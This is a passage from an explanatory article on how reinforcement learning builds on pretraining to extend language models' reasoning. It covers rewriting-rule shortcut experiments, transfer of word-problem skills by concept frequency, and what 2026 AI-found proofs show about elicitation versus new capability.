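Success also depends on the kind of combination. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. Its success rate on several unseen combinations, such as a rotating box that also moves, rose from near zero to 60–70 percent, but it stayed near zero on types of motion that required a different approach. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that training on Countdown carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to new arrangements of the calculation, though some arrangements remained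 difficult.

### Building shortcuts from single steps

Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided the uncertainty about Llama's pretraining by training a small transformer from scratch on an artificial system of rewriting rules. One rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another "bc" with "a". The pretraining data contained only chains of these single steps and their reverses. In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long word to a given symbol, and it was rewarded only if its answer was correctly formatted and had the right final symbol.

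The model had 256 tokens for each answer, which was too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time. It could still solve them with a shortcut, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". The base model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems of that difficulty within 16 tries. Shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations, and the model increasingly reused the ones it had found.

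Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off, because the model also copied invalid steps that happened to appear in successful answers. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and five failures. GRPO gives each success an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The advantages of the six attempts with the invalid step add up to about −1.2, so training discourages the step. Rejection fine-tuning reinforces it, because it discards the failures and trains only on the successes.

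The length limit weakens the experiment because the base model might have solved more of the hard problems with a higher limit. The training clearly produced new shortcuts, but it is less clear whether it let the model find answers it couldn't find before. A second experiment, in which Qwen3-4B simplified logic circuits, had a similar limit. The starting model solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted the limit, but almost none of the longer ones in 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 tries each. In seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a simplification that its training had never required.

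Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied how often pretraining included the steps that shorten a word. Models pretrained on few such steps never reliably learned shortcuts. In a control, they kept these steps as common as in a more successful run but made them follow one another less often. That model did about as badly as one trained on fewer of them. What reinforcement learning can build on therefore depends on how often the steps appear together in pretraining, as well as on how many there are.

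### How common a rare context has to be

Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested the effect of concept frequency most directly. They generated arithmetic word problems in which the same calculation could be about animals in a zoo or schools in a city, and measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations. They pretrained transformers with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of these problems, then used reinforcement learning on about 200,000 more problems. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

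In the main experiment, zoo problems of 2 to 20 operations made up most of the pretraining data. School problems made up 0, 0.1, 1 or 10 percent of that data and had only two operations. In reinforcement learning, half of the problems were about schools, with up to 20 operations. Two further experiments varied the share of school problems in reinforcement learning and the difficulty of the school problems in pretraining.

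| School problems in pretraining | Their difficulty | Share in reinforcement learning | Result on school problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% | fails to transfer |
| 0.1% | 2 operations | 50% | fails to transfer |
| 1% | 2 operations | 50% | transfers, even to 20 operations |
| 10% | 2 operations | 50% | transfers |
| 1% | 2 operations | 0–1% | little transfer |
| 1% | 2 operations | 10% | pass@128 rises by more than 76 points |
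| 0.1% | 2 to 20 operations | 0% | substantial transfer |

If the model had seen enough easy school problems in pretraining, reinforcement learning could extend what it had learned from zoo problems to school problems, even if it had never seen difficult school problems. Without the easy ones it made no progress, presumably because it almost never earned a reward.

However, one percent is not a general threshold. In the last row, a tenth as many school problems were enough because they covered the full range of difficulty, and the model needed no school problems in reinforcement learning. Pretraining on such varied examples may itself have taught the model to apply the harder calculations to schools. The image studies also found that more varied combinations could help more than additional pictures.

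The experiment can't separate the effect of the share of school problems from the effect of their number, since the total amount of data stayed the same. If the shares refer to tokens, 1 percent is 100 million tokens. In a pretraining run of 10 trillion tokens, the same number would be only 0.001 percent of the data, and it is unknown whether that would still be enough.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue also varied the difficulty of the problems used for reinforcement learning, after pretraining on problems of up to 10 operations. On those problems, reinforcement learning improved success on a single try but not pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues found for standard maths. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42 points. When they trained on problems of 17 to 20 operations, rewards hardly increased. They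 advise developers to choose problems that the model fails on one try but solves within many, and to update the selection as the model improves.

### What the proofs of 2026 add to the dispute

Researchers were still debating in October 2026 whether reinforcement learning can teach a model abilities that its base model lacks, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) argues that apparently conflicting findings often reflect how well the base model already suits the task.

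In the same year, AI systems proved mathematical statements that had been open for decades. The models can't have copied these proofs from their training data, because nobody had written them, but they could have combined methods they learned in pretraining. The systems had also been through several stages of training, which may have included fine-tuning on written solutions as well as reinforcement learning. Some of the success may also come from how people use the systems, such as running many attempts and keeping the one that passes a check. We can't tell from the proofs alone which of these supplied the ability.

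Long proofs make it even harder to distinguish elicitation from a new capability, because a small gain in reliability at each step can determine whether a model ever finishes. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps and the base model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, independently and without correcting its mistakes. It would complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion tries. If training raises the success rate per step to 99 percent, the model completes it about once in seven or eight tries. This looks like elicitation if we judge single steps, which the base model could nearly always do, but like a new capability if we judge the whole proof, which the base model would not have completed in any realistic number of tries.

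To find out which training stage mattered, a developer could save the model after each one and give every version the same problems, tools and number of tries, with a program to check the proofs. Lucky guesses would be unlikely, because a proof has to be right at every step. If the base model failed even with far more tries than the final model needed, later training must have enabled the model to find the proof. The developer would then have to repeat the later stages separately to learn whether the examples or the rewards were responsible.
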